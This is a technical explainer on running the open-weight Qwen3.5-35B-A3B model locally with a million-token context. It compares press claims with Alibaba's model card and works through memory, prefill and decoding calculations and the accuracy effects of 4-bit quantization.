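# Running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B locally with a million-token context on consumer hardware

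## The February 2026 release and the million-token claim

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a large language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next in a text. The model has open weights, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and run it. Running a model on one's own hardware is called local inference. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Local inference keeps documents private and has no fee per question, but it is limited by the user's machine, usually first by its memory.

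In late February 2026 the Qwen team claimed that a compressed copy of this model could handle more than one million tokens on a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word, and a million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words. The technology press repeated the claim and added, on different evidence, that the new models performed as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial hosted model from Anthropic.

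### What Alibaba released

The release consisted of three downloadable models, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and one hosted-only model, Qwen3.5-Flash. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had come out in mid-February. The project's news list dates the three downloadable models to 24 February (Qwen, 2026). Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists Flash as a closed-weights model of 25 February. Chinese business coverage, such as Zhang and Xing's *Alibaba Expands Qwen Open Source Push with Three New Mid-Size Models*, dates the open models to the 25th as well. Time zones may account for the difference.

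The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reports that all three open models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. A company can therefore build the 35B-A3B into a product without asking Alibaba for permission.

In the model's name, "35B" stands for 35 billion total parameters and "A3B" for the 3 billion that are active for any one token. The model uses only some of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. According to Alibaba's model card (the specification sheet that accompanies the weights), which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces on its page *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, there are 256 experts, and each token passes through eight that the router selects and one that all tokens share.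 The 27B has no "A" in its name because, as vLLM's *Qwen3.5-27B* describes it, it is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

Despite the "A3B" in its name, the model needs enough memory for all 35 billion parameters, not just 3 billion, because the next token may use quite different experts. The design saves time by reducing the arithmetic per token.

### Why memory decides the matter

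A graphics card does its calculations on data in its own fast memory, or VRAM. Most desktop computers keep this separate from the main memory that the processor uses. Apple's laptops and some other machines instead have unified memory, which the processor and graphics unit share. Either way, the memory has to hold the model's parameters and its record of the text it is working on, both of which are large.

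As a language model reads each token, it computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. It stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text each time it writes another word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Because the cache grows with every token, the usable window on a home machine is often limited by how much cache fits in memory. Qwen3.5 has an advantage because only a quarter of its layers keep a cache that grows this way. The Kaitchup (2026), a newsletter about running AI on a budget, attributes the model's low memory use on long texts to this small cache.

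At the usual 16 bits each, the model's 35 billion parameters still take up about 70 GB, more than twice what a 32 GB card can hold. The standard remedy is quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up roughly 17.5 GB before overheads, which leaves room on the card for a cache. Quantization can shrink the cache too. The Kaitchup judged the Qwen3.5 models too large for consumer cards at full precision but expected them to become practical after quantization, adding that early experiments suggested they were unusually robust to it.

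### The wording of the claim and where it came from

The best-known version of the claim comes from the technology news site VentureBeat, which reported that the 35B-A3B "can now exceed a 1 million token context length" on consumer graphics cards with 32 GB of VRAM. It also reported over 800,000 tokens for the 27B, and a million or more for the 122B-A10B on server cards with 80 GB. It attributed these context lengths to "near-lossless accuracy under 4-bit weight and KV cache quantization".

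These figures are Alibaba's. *WTF Happened in December 2025?* (2026), an issue of Latent Space's daily AI newsletter covering 24 and 25 February, collected the technical claims that the Qwen team had posted on Twitter. It lists the same near-lossless accuracy with 4-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, and the same context lengths of 800,000 tokens and up for the 27B, more than a million for the 35B-A3B on 32 GB, and a million and up for the 122B-A10B on 80 GB. Latent Space labelled the list "as posted, not independently verified here". VentureBeat stated the context figures as facts about the product, without such a label.

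Latent Space lists the accuracy claim and the context claim separately, but VentureBeat presented the first as making the second possible. That is a sensible reading, since a million-token window is of little use if compression ruins the model's accuracy. The reporter also added the advice to businesses, including the suggestion that they could analyse huge document collections behind a company firewall.

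Neither account gives a measurement to support "near-lossless". Both omit which test the Qwen team ran, how long the texts were, and how much accuracy the model lost. These details matter because a 4-bit model might do very well on short questions and worse at the far end of a long document. Both accounts also omit how long a consumer card would take to read a million tokens. The claim therefore concerns capacity and doesn't establish whether the model answers well, or in a tolerable time, when the window is full.

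The model card includes a qualification that the news reports left out. The downloadable model's native context, the window it supports without any change of settings, is 262,144 tokens. According to the card, the user can extend this to 1,010,000 tokens, but must first switch on YaRN, which rescales how the model encodes each token's position. The claim of "more than one million" is therefore correct, but only by 1%. Only the hosted Qwen3.5-Flash has a million-token context by default, as GMT8 Press (2026) noted in its summary of the launch announcement. Because Flash is the hosted version of the 35B-A3B, readers could easily assume that the download has the same default.

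The 27B's smaller figure of 800,000 tokens presumably reflects what fits in memory, since its model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-27B*, gives the same upper limit of 1,010,000. This suggests that the Qwen team worked out memory budgets for particular graphics cards rather than simply repeating the software limit.

Alibaba wrote the 35B-A3B's model card with servers in mind. Its example commands for the native context window split the uncompressed model across eight GPUs. Alibaba suggests a shorter window for people who run out of memory, but recommends keeping at least 128,000 tokens because the model reasons at length before it answers, and that reasoning also takes up space in the window.

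### The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Toolradar's *Qwen3.5 in the Media* lists a VentureBeat article, dated 26 February, whose headline said the new models "offer Sonnet 4.5 performance on local computers". The article itself claimed that they beat both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, on third-party benchmarks. Outside groups devised most of these tests, but the scores and the article's chart came from Alibaba.

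Alibaba's model card has two tables of results. The first covers language tasks (knowledge, mathematics, coding, long texts and tool use) and compares the Qwen models with GPT-5 mini and others, but not with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet appears only in the second table, on images and video. There the 35B-A3B beats Sonnet on almost every test for which both have a score. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, it scored 75.1 to Sonnet's 68.4. The exception is OSWorld-Verified, in which a model carries out tasks by operating a desktop computer. Sonnet scored 61.4 and the 35B-A3B 54.5. Two other Qwen models in the release did better than the 35B-A3B, at 58.0 and 56.2, but still scored below Sonnet.

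So the card supports a narrower claim, that the 35B-A3B beats Sonnet 4.5 at understanding images and video in Alibaba's own runs. It doesn't compare the two models on programming, which many readers would have had in mind on seeing Sonnet's name. The closest comparison is with GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real software bugs, where the 35B-A3B scores slightly lower, 69.2 to 72.0.

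Several figures in the press coverage do not match the card.

| Test | As reported | On Alibaba's card |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual knowledge (MMMLU) | VentureBeat: 35B-A3B ahead of GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 4.5 | 35B-A3B 85.2, GPT-5 mini 86.2, no Sonnet score |
| Terminal coding (Terminal Bench 2) | The Decoder: Sonnet 4.5 leads with 49.4 | 49.4 is the score of Qwen's 122B-A10B; no Sonnet score |
| Embodied reasoning (ERQA) | The Decoder: Sonnet 4.5 leads with 64.7 | Sonnet 45.0, 35B-A3B 64.8 |
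| Mathematics (HMMT, February 2025) | The Decoder: GPT-5 mini leads with 92.0 | 92.0 is the score of Qwen's 27B; GPT-5 mini 89.2 |

The Decoder's errors look like misread columns in a crowded chart. All three disfavor Alibaba, giving Sonnet or GPT-5 mini a lead that the card gives to a Qwen model. The card is the more reliable source for what Alibaba reported.

The words "on local computers" raise another problem. Alibaba's tables give scores for each model as released and none for a 4-bit copy, but the headline applies those scores to the compressed version that a home user would have to run. There is little wrong with that if 4-bit storage is near-lossless, so the headline also depends on that claim, which Latent Space had passed on without verifying.

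Early outside reactions were mixed. Latent Space reported one developer's view that the 35B-A3B made local agents (programs that let a model use tools to carry out a task in many steps) noticeably more reliable. It also reported a user's test of coding models on 70 tasks from real software projects. Even the 397B model struggled when a task required coordinated changes to several files, and a compressed copy of GLM-4.7, a rival open model, outscored every Qwen3.5 model. Commenters objected that the choice of agent software can shift such results by more than half, so the ranking is weak evidence about any single model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, ranked the hosted version 28th of the 165 models it was tracking when Flash came out, which is high for a model with 3 billion active parameters.

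### Earlier and later models

Alibaba had already released two open-weight models with million-token windows, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, in January 2025. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen releases open-source model that handles 1 million input tokens* described them as the first publicly available models with windows of that length. They used sparse attention, which consults only the parts of the text that seem most important, and processed million-token inputs three to seven times faster than conventional methods. The 14B model found every number that testers had hidden in very long documents, but The Decoder likened this sort of test to an expensive Ctrl+F, since finding a string doesn't require understanding the document. The 2026 release brought the million-token window to a single gaming graphics card.

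Newer Qwen models have since overtaken the February release. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same total and active parameter counts, followed in spring 2026, and Qwen presented it mainly as an upgrade for programming. By 22 April, Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, was running the dense 27B model at home with a context window of 65,536 tokens, using a compressed file of 16.8 GB instead of the original 55.6 GB. By June, the investor Tunguz was calling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the de facto standard for local coding. He reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 73.4, compared with 69.2 on the model card for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6.

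On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which, like its predecessor, has an Apache 2.0 license and about 3 billion active parameters. Its native context is 1,048,576 tokens, so users no longer need rescaling to reach a million. According to *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Alibaba promises that a quantized copy runs smoothly on a single consumer card. It promised the same in February, but the new model is better.

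The new model's download page lists about 57 billion parameters, 22 billion more than its name suggests. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* attributes about 20 billion of the extra parameters to a table of short word sequences and the other 2 billion to helping the model predict several tokens at once. The table can stay on an ordinary solid-state drive, from which the program fetches only the rows it needs. With the table there, the 3-bit files need about 18 GB of memory, according to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that prepares compressed models for home use. The 4-bit files need between 20.5 and 24.7 GB. These figures cover only the weights, and the KV cache needs additional memory. For a device with 18 GB total, Unsloth recommends one of the smallest 3-bit files and a short context.

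## Calculation: the memory and time a million tokens need

The memory totals and operation counts below are calculations from the dimensions in Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, not measurements or figures that Alibaba published. By these calculations, a million tokens fit on a 32 GB card with several gigabytes to spare if the weights and cache are both 4-bit. Reading that many tokens takes a long time, because most of the work grows with the square of the text's length.

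### Forty layers in ten groups

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, which a stack of layers adjusts one after another. According to Alibaba's model card, the model has 40 layers in ten identical groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. Each layer also has its own 256 experts. The DeltaNet or attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the experts then process each token separately.

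In a full-attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each token, each a list of numbers. It scores every earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by that token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. The higher the score, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the result. The model does this in 16 parallel heads, each with its own queries. Since a later token may match any earlier key, the program has to keep all the keys and their values in the KV cache.

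A Gated DeltaNet layer also computes queries, keys and values, but merges each new key and value into a fixed-size state and then discards them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training such models, describes three DeltaNet layers for each attention layer as a compromise that three teams reached independently. Equal numbers of the two layer types wasted memory on cache, while a ratio of seven to one lost recall. The model depends heavily on its DeltaNet layers. Removing them multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82.

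### Why the Gated DeltaNet state does not grow

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the rule by which each head updates its state:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here t is the token's position in the text. Sₜ₋₁ is the state before the token and Sₜ is the state after it. In this model, each state is a matrix, or table, of 128 × 128 numbers. The key kₜ and the value vₜ are columns of 128 numbers. The raised T turns a column into a row, so vₜkₜᵀ is a 128 × 128 table containing every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer also computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from the token. αₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and βₜ sets how strongly the new token changes it.

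The rule is easier to follow after some rearrangement:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The layer first fades the old state by multiplying it by αₜ. When the text changes subject, an αₜ close to zero clears out the old content quickly. The layer then multiplies the faded state by the new key, which gives the value the state currently associates with that key. It subtracts this from the new value vₜ and writes the difference back for that key, scaled by βₜ. If βₜ were exactly 1 and the key had length 1, the state would now return vₜ for that key, and the results for keys at right angles to it would change only through the fading. Finally, the layer multiplies the updated state by the query qₜ to get the output Sₜqₜ.

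Every term in the rule is a 128 × 128 table, so the state is the same size after the millionth token as after the first. The model has 30 such layers with 32 value heads each, so the states hold 30 × 32 × 128 × 128, or about 15.7 million, numbers in total. At 32 bits each, these take up 63 MB, about 0.2% of the memory on a 32 GB card.

But a table of this size has limited capacity. A space of 128 dimensions has at most 128 directions at right angles to one another, so once a head has stored more than 128 associations, some of them must interfere. Yang and colleagues call these "memory collisions". They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether the models could find a number hidden in filler text. The pure Gated DeltaNet model succeeded 99.8% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 92.2% at 4,000, but only 29.6% at 8,000. Mamba2, an earlier design that fades its state but doesn't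 correct it, fell to 17.0% at 8,000.

Those were small models, and Qwen3.5's 960 states together hold far more. But no fixed-size state can keep an exact record of a million tokens. If the model can quote a figure from page 40 of a 2,000-page document, it is probably because the ten full-attention layers still have that page's keys and values in the cache.

### Why all 35 billion parameters need storing

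Nearly all of the parameters belong to experts. Each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 512 numbers, or about 3.1 million parameters. Each of the 40 layers has 256 experts, which makes 10,240 experts with 32.2 billion parameters in total. In each layer, a token passes through nine experts, eight chosen and one shared. Across all 40 layers, these contain 1.1 billion parameters. Most of the rest of the 3 billion active parameters are in the attention layers, the DeltaNet layers and the table that turns the final result into a choice of word.

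The program can't load a token's experts in advance, because the router selects eight of the 256 experts in each layer only after the previous layer has finished. If it selected them uniformly at random, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer. Real routing is less even, but during prefill, when the model reads the prompt, programs process hundreds or thousands of tokens together and so need almost all of the experts at once.

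Some of the experts can stay in ordinary memory instead of VRAM. KTransformers, one of the programs Alibaba recommends for running the model, lets them do so by dividing the work between the graphics card and the main processor. This frees space on the card but slows the model down.

### The KV cache

Storing separate keys and values for all 16 heads would be expensive, so the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. Here the 16 query heads share two sets, which cuts the cache to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Each key and each value has 256 numbers, so the cache for one token contains:

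10 layers × 2 key-value heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 10,240 numbers

At 16 bits per value, the KV cache takes 20,480 bytes per token, or 20.7 GB for the full window of 1,010,000 tokens. The DeltaNet state takes 63 MB, as much as only 3,072 tokens of this cache.

Quantization shrinks the cache in proportion to the bits used per number. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, the usual 8-bit and 4-bit cache formats store numbers in blocks of 32 that share a 16-bit scale factor. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so the cache for the full window takes 11.0 GB at 8.5 bits or 5.8 GB at 4.5 bits.

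Extending the window with YaRN doesn't affect these figures, because YaRN changes how the model encodes position in 64 of the 256 numbers in each key but doesn't add more numbers.

### Weights and cache on a 32 GB card

Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) lists the company's main 4-bit file at 20.7 GB, up from 19.2 GB before an update on 5 March. (The 16-bit cache is also 20.7 GB, by coincidence.) The 4-bit file averages about 4.7 bits per parameter because Unsloth stores the parts that compression damages most at higher precision. Other 4-bit copies are similar in size. One from AxionML, which prepares compressed models for servers, is about 20 GB.

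A card sold as 32 GB holds 34.4 billion bytes. The table shows how much of that the weights and a full cache would use.

| Bits per number in the cache | Cache for 1,010,000 tokens | Weights and cache | Left on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.7 GB | 41.4 GB | 7.0 GB too little |
| 8.5 | 11.0 GB | 31.7 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 4.5 | 5.8 GB | 26.5 GB | 7.8 GB |

A million tokens fit only if the user compresses the cache as well as the weights, as Alibaba's claim specified. AxionML's copy leaves the cache at its original precision, so it would need more than 40 GB.

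The program needs some of the remaining VRAM as working buffers for its calculations, and the desktop display may use some too. The size of the buffers depends on the software. Suppose a program read the prompt 512 tokens at a time and stored all the attention scores for one layer before using them. Near the end of a million-token text, the scores would take up 33 GB at 32 bits each, about as much as the card's total VRAM. Programs avoid this with FlashAttention, which merges the steps of attention into one so that the intermediate results never go to main graphics memory (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026, *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*). The user can free a little more space by leaving out the part of the model that processes images, using a setting given in Alibaba's model card.

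Tests on an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB, give some evidence of how much memory is enough. The MiniCPM Team compared *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) with the older Qwen3-8B, which has full attention in all 36 layers. Without compression, Qwen3-8B ran out of memory at 128,000 tokens. This agrees with the arithmetic, since 16.4 GB of weights and 19.3 GB of cache come to 35.7 GB, slightly more than the card holds. With 4-bit weights, it failed at 256,000 tokens, where the cache alone would take 38.7 GB.

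The uncompressed Qwen3-8B also failed at 512,000 tokens on a 96 GB card, although its weights and cache should have left about a tenth of the memory free. In the table, the 8-bit cache leaves 8% of the card's memory free and the 4-bit cache leaves 23%. So a million tokens with an 8-bit cache may work in one program and fail in another, while a 4-bit cache leaves a reasonable margin.

The native window of 262,144 tokens needs only 5.4 GB of cache at 16 bits, which brings the total to 26.1 GB, so a 32 GB card can hold the full native window without compressing the cache. With 2 GB kept free for buffers, the same card can hold about 570,000 tokens at 16 bits.

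A 24 GB card can't hold both the 20.7 GB file and a million-token cache at 4.5 bits. The smallest 4-bit file in Unsloth's comparison, which comes from another supplier, is 16.4 GB. Using it brings the total to 22.2 GB, which would fit in theory, but the smaller file is less accurate. These calculations should also apply to the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, since a user in Hugging Face's *Architectural Comparison* listed the same layers and dimensions for it.

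### Comparison with other designs

If all 40 layers used full attention with the same heads, the cache would be four times as large. A million tokens would take 83 GB at 16 bits, or 23.3 GB at 4.5 bits. Even at 4.5 bits, the cache and weights would total 44 GB, so compression alone would not fit a million tokens on this card. With a 4.5-bit cache and 2 GB free for buffers, an all-attention version could fit about 500,000 tokens.

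The Qwen3.5-27B, for which Alibaba gave the lower figure of 800,000 tokens, has fewer parameters than the 35B-A3B but needs more memory for long texts. Its Hugging Face model card lists 64 layers, 16 of which use full attention, with four key-value heads of 256 numbers each. It therefore stores 32,768 numbers per token, 3.2 times as many as the 35B-A3B. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long texts, describes the same split in the later Qwen3.6-27B and attributes most of the storage problem to the 16 full-attention layers.

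At 4.5 bits, the 27B's cache takes 18,432 bytes per token. With Willison's 16.8 GB compressed file of the Qwen3.6 version and 2 GB set aside for buffers, a 32 GB card has room for about 840,000 tokens, close to Alibaba's "800,000 and up". The estimate depends on the file and buffer sizes, and would be about 950,000 with no buffers. Still, the agreement is good evidence that available memory determined Alibaba's figure for the 27B.

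On the same assumptions, the 35B-A3B would have room for about two million tokens, but its position settings limit it to 1,010,000.

### How long it takes to read a million tokens

Most of the arithmetic during prefill comes from two sources. The first is the active parameters. Each is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 3 billion of them require 6 billion operations per token, or 6 billion × n for a prompt of n tokens.

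The second is attention, in which the model compares pairs of tokens. For one pair in one head, comparing a query with a key takes 256 multiplications and 256 additions, and adding in the value takes as many again, or 1,024 operations in total. With 16 heads in each of ten layers, that is 163,840 operations per pair. Sharing keys and values between heads saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations, because each head still makes its own comparisons. The model compares each token only with itself and earlier tokens, so n tokens form about n²/2 pairs, and attention takes about 81,920 × n² operations.

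The two amounts are equal when n is about 73,000. Doubling the text roughly doubles the work below that length, where most of the arithmetic is in the parameters, and quadruples it far above that length. At 1,010,000 tokens, attention takes about 14 times as many operations as the parameters do, and the total is about 90 quadrillion operations.

Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, timed this model at 16-bit precision on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre card. The table compares their times with the calculated ones. The times for everything except attention are approximate because they are the difference between their whole-model and attention times, which they measured in slightly different ways.

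| Prompt length | Whole model | Full-attention layers | Everything else | Attention ÷ everything else, measured in time | The same ratio, calculated in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 4.8 s | 2.4 s | 2.3 s | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 256K | 14.8 s | 9.6 s | 5.2 s | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 512K | 49.2 s | 39.3 s | 9.9 s | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 1M | 173.5 s | 156.2 s | 17.3 s | 9.1 | 14.3 |

The measured time spent on attention goes up about fourfold with each doubling of the context, as calculated. But the calculation overestimates attention's share of the time. Attention overtakes the rest of the model at around 128,000 tokens rather than the calculated 73,000, and at a million tokens it takes nine times as long as the rest rather than 14. The card evidently performs attention operations faster than the others, probably because attention consists of large, regular multiplications, while the experts split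 the work into many small ones.

The H200 averaged about 555 trillion operations per second at a million tokens. A home card is slower. If it sustained 200 trillion, it would take seven and a half minutes to read 1,010,000 tokens, and at 100 trillion it would take 15 minutes. These are estimates, and the actual rate can be lower, depending on the program and the card.

For comparison, *MiniCPM-SALA* describes a model with 9 billion parameters, all of them active. The model took 250.3 seconds to read 1,024K tokens on an A6000D, which has 96 GB of memory and is not a consumer card. The model also processed 1,024K tokens on the 32 GB RTX 5090.

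MiniCPM-SALA's time isn't a direct guide to Qwen3.5's because the designs differ. Both models use a fixed-size state in three-quarters of their layers, but in the rest MiniCPM-SALA uses sparse attention and Qwen3.5 uses full attention. Going from 256K to 1,024K tokens made MiniCPM-SALA's reading time 4.9 times as long, compared with 11.7 times for Qwen3.5 on the H200. Qwen3.5 has fewer active parameters but does far more attention work at this length, so it would probably be slower on the same card. If the A6000D ran Qwen3.5 at only the operations per second that MiniCPM-SALA's parameters account for, reading a million tokens would take about 21 minutes.

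4-bit weights help the model fit in memory, but the same tests show that they don't make prefill faster. The quantized MiniCPM-SALA took 256.9 seconds, slightly longer than the original. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the card can calculate, because each weight, once loaded, is used for many tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues cut the reading time on the H200 from 173.5 to 57.4 seconds without retraining the model. Their method puts similar keys into groups of about 2,048. It then compares each query with the average key of each group, and after that only with the tokens in the best-matching groups, about a sixteenth of the text. The work still grows with the square of the length, but with a smaller constant factor. The method keeps the full KV cache, so it doesn't reduce the memory needed.

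A simpler way to save time is to split the document. Four prompts of 256K tokens would take about 59 seconds in total on the H200, a third of the time for a single million-token prompt. But the model then can't connect passages in different parts, which may be the reason for wanting a long window.

The long wait happens only once per document if the program keeps the KV cache and the DeltaNet states, because a follow-up question then requires reading only the new tokens. If the user edits the beginning of the document, the program can cut the KV cache back to any earlier token, but it can't undo the updates to the DeltaNet states. It needs a copy of those states saved at a point in the text before the edit. Otherwise, it must read the document again from the start.

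### How fast the model writes with a full window

In decoding, the model writes one token at a time, and the card's memory read speed usually limits how fast it can do so. For each new token, the program has to read the active parameters and the entire KV cache. The 3 billion active parameters take up 1.8 GB at 4.7 bits each, and with a short prompt there is little more to read. With 1,010,000 tokens, a 4-bit cache adds 5.8 GB, bringing the total to 7.6 GB, a little over four times as much as with a short prompt. An 8-bit cache would bring it to about seven times as much.

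If reading memory took all the time, the model would write about four times more slowly with a full 4-bit cache than with an empty one. At 16 bits, the program reads about 3.2 times as much data per token at 1M tokens as at 128K, but on the H200 Kobayashi and colleagues measured only a 2.25-fold increase in time per token, from 5.72 to 12.87 milliseconds. Much of the time per token goes on work that doesn't depend on the cache, such as starting the many small steps in each layer.

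This fixed overhead may be relatively high in hybrid models. In tests described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which used the same mix of layers for a coding assistant handling short prompts for one user at a time, every hybrid version was substantially slower than a pure-attention model of the same size. The developers blamed immature software rather than the design, and expected the gap to shrink. The hybrid layers are meant for long texts, so someone who only asks short questions gains little from them.

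Dürrmeier and Lerner timed decoding in other models on three generations of Nvidia workstation cards with 24, 48 and 96 GB of memory. They timed a single block of calculations, because most language models repeat the same block many times. This let them test lengths at which the full models would not have fitted in memory. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, attention took half of the time at only 8,000 tokens and more than 90% at the longest lengths, up to a million. In three Qwen3 models, it took nearly all of the time at a million tokens, although the largest of the three no longer fitted on the oldest card at that length.

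Those models have attention in every layer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has it in only one layer in four, and in the H200 timings attention takes 16% of decoding time with 128K tokens and 48% with a million. The comparison isn't exact because the hardware and software differ, but the hybrid design should produce this kind of difference.

Dürrmeier and Lerner also found that a faster card may not help much. Between the two newest generations, the fixed part of the Qwen3 blocks became 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast, but attention at the longest lengths sped up by only about 12% in the two smaller models. On the newest card, attention in Qwen3-8B used just 21% of the available memory bandwidth, because the software divided the work among the attention heads and there were too few to keep the card busy. Flash-Decoding, which splits the cache into segments and processes them in parallel, can address this, but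 the software they tested didn't select it automatically.

This could affect Qwen3.5 even more, because it has only two key-value heads, compared with Qwen3-8B's eight. The newest card and the RTX 5090 are both rated at 1,792 GB per second, and at that speed reading a 5.8 GB cache takes about 3 milliseconds. At 21% of that speed it takes about 15 milliseconds, which would limit the model to fewer than 65 tokens per second before counting any other work. On the H200, where the software was better suited to the task, attention read the cache at about three-quarters of the card's rated speed. At long context lengths, the choice of software may therefore matter as much as the choice of card.

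Dürrmeier and Lerner question whether local models need compression at all. They propose keeping the cache outside the card and fetching each layer's share while the card does other calculations. By their estimate, the connection between the card and the rest of the computer is nearly fast enough on the middle generation and fast enough on the newest. They acknowledge that current hardware can't start the transfers at the right moment, and that faster attention would leave less time for them.

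With a million tokens of context, keeping Qwen3.5's 16-bit cache in main memory would limit generation to three tokens per second at best. Each full-attention layer has about 2.1 GB of cache, and the fastest connection on the tested cards carries roughly 63 GB per second. One layer's cache would therefore take 33 milliseconds to transfer, longer than the H200 needed to produce an entire token, and ten layers would take a third of a second. A 4-bit cache in main memory would raise the limit to about 11 tokens per second. Compressing the cache so that it stays on the card is much faster, provided that the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

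## Controlled tests: what 4-bit storage does to accuracy

To measure the effect of compression, testers run a model and its compressed copy on the same text and compare their predictions. Storing the weights of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 4 bits loses little accuracy. Fewer tests cover the KV cache, and in the most detailed one, nearly all the accuracy loss was on long documents, which are the reason to want a large context window.

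### Storing weights in 4 bits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Weights are mostly small fractions, so a quantization program splits them into blocks and gives each block a scale, a number that turns the whole numbers back into fractions. Suppose a block has these eight weights:

0.12, −0.31, 0.04, 0.70, −0.22, 0.48, −0.09, −0.56

The program divides the largest, 0.70, by 7 to get a scale of 0.10. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 1, −3, 0, 7, −2, 5, −1 and −6. When the model runs, the program multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.7, −0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6. No weight is off by more than half the scale, or 0.05.

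A single large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and six of the other seven weights would become zero. Small blocks limit how many weights an outlier can affect. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) tested blocks of 16 on Qwen3.8-27B, a later Qwen model that also has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The test compressed both the weights and the numbers passed between layers. Some of those numbers were dozens of times larger than average, yet the typical rounding error was similar in every type of layer, between 7.5% and 9.2%.

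Smaller blocks need more scales, which take up more memory. The MXFP4 format has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit to each weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. Nvidia's NVFP4 has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it takes 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K, a common format in llama.cpp, also uses 4.5 bits. It groups 256 weights into eight blocks, each with a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and adds two 16-bit numbers for the whole group, which makes 1,024 + 96 + 32 = 1,152 bits. MXFP4 is smaller partly because its scales can only be powers of two, so they often fit a block less well.

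### Calibration and the usual measures

A rounding error matters more if the model multiplies that weight by large inputs. To find out which weights these are, the quantizer runs the original model on sample text and records the average squared size of each input. The resulting table is called an importance matrix, or imatrix. The program then chooses scales and roundings that make this sum as small as possible:

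Σ aᵢ (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the original weight, ŵᵢ is its compressed version and aᵢ is the average squared input. This kind of calibration involves no retraining. Unsloth found that it helped at every bit width, and most at the lowest ones.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a test text. For each position, the tester notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

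perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 6.5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity averages over positions and uses only the probability given to the actual next token, so improvements at some positions can hide damage at others.

KL divergence compares the full list of probabilities. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the copy gives it qᵢ, the divergence at that position is:

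KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the original assigns three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the copy assigns them 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence is 0.027. Testers usually report the mean over all positions and the 99.9th percentile, a level that only one position in a thousand exceeds.

### Unsloth's tests of this model

Unsloth published KL divergence results for 121 configurations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, varying the precision of one type of layer at a time. Two of the three tables in each expert tolerated 3 bits well, and the third, which produces the expert's output, was slightly more sensitive. The attention layers and the output part of the DeltaNet layers were much more sensitive, and storing the DeltaNet output part at 2 bits sharply increased the divergence.

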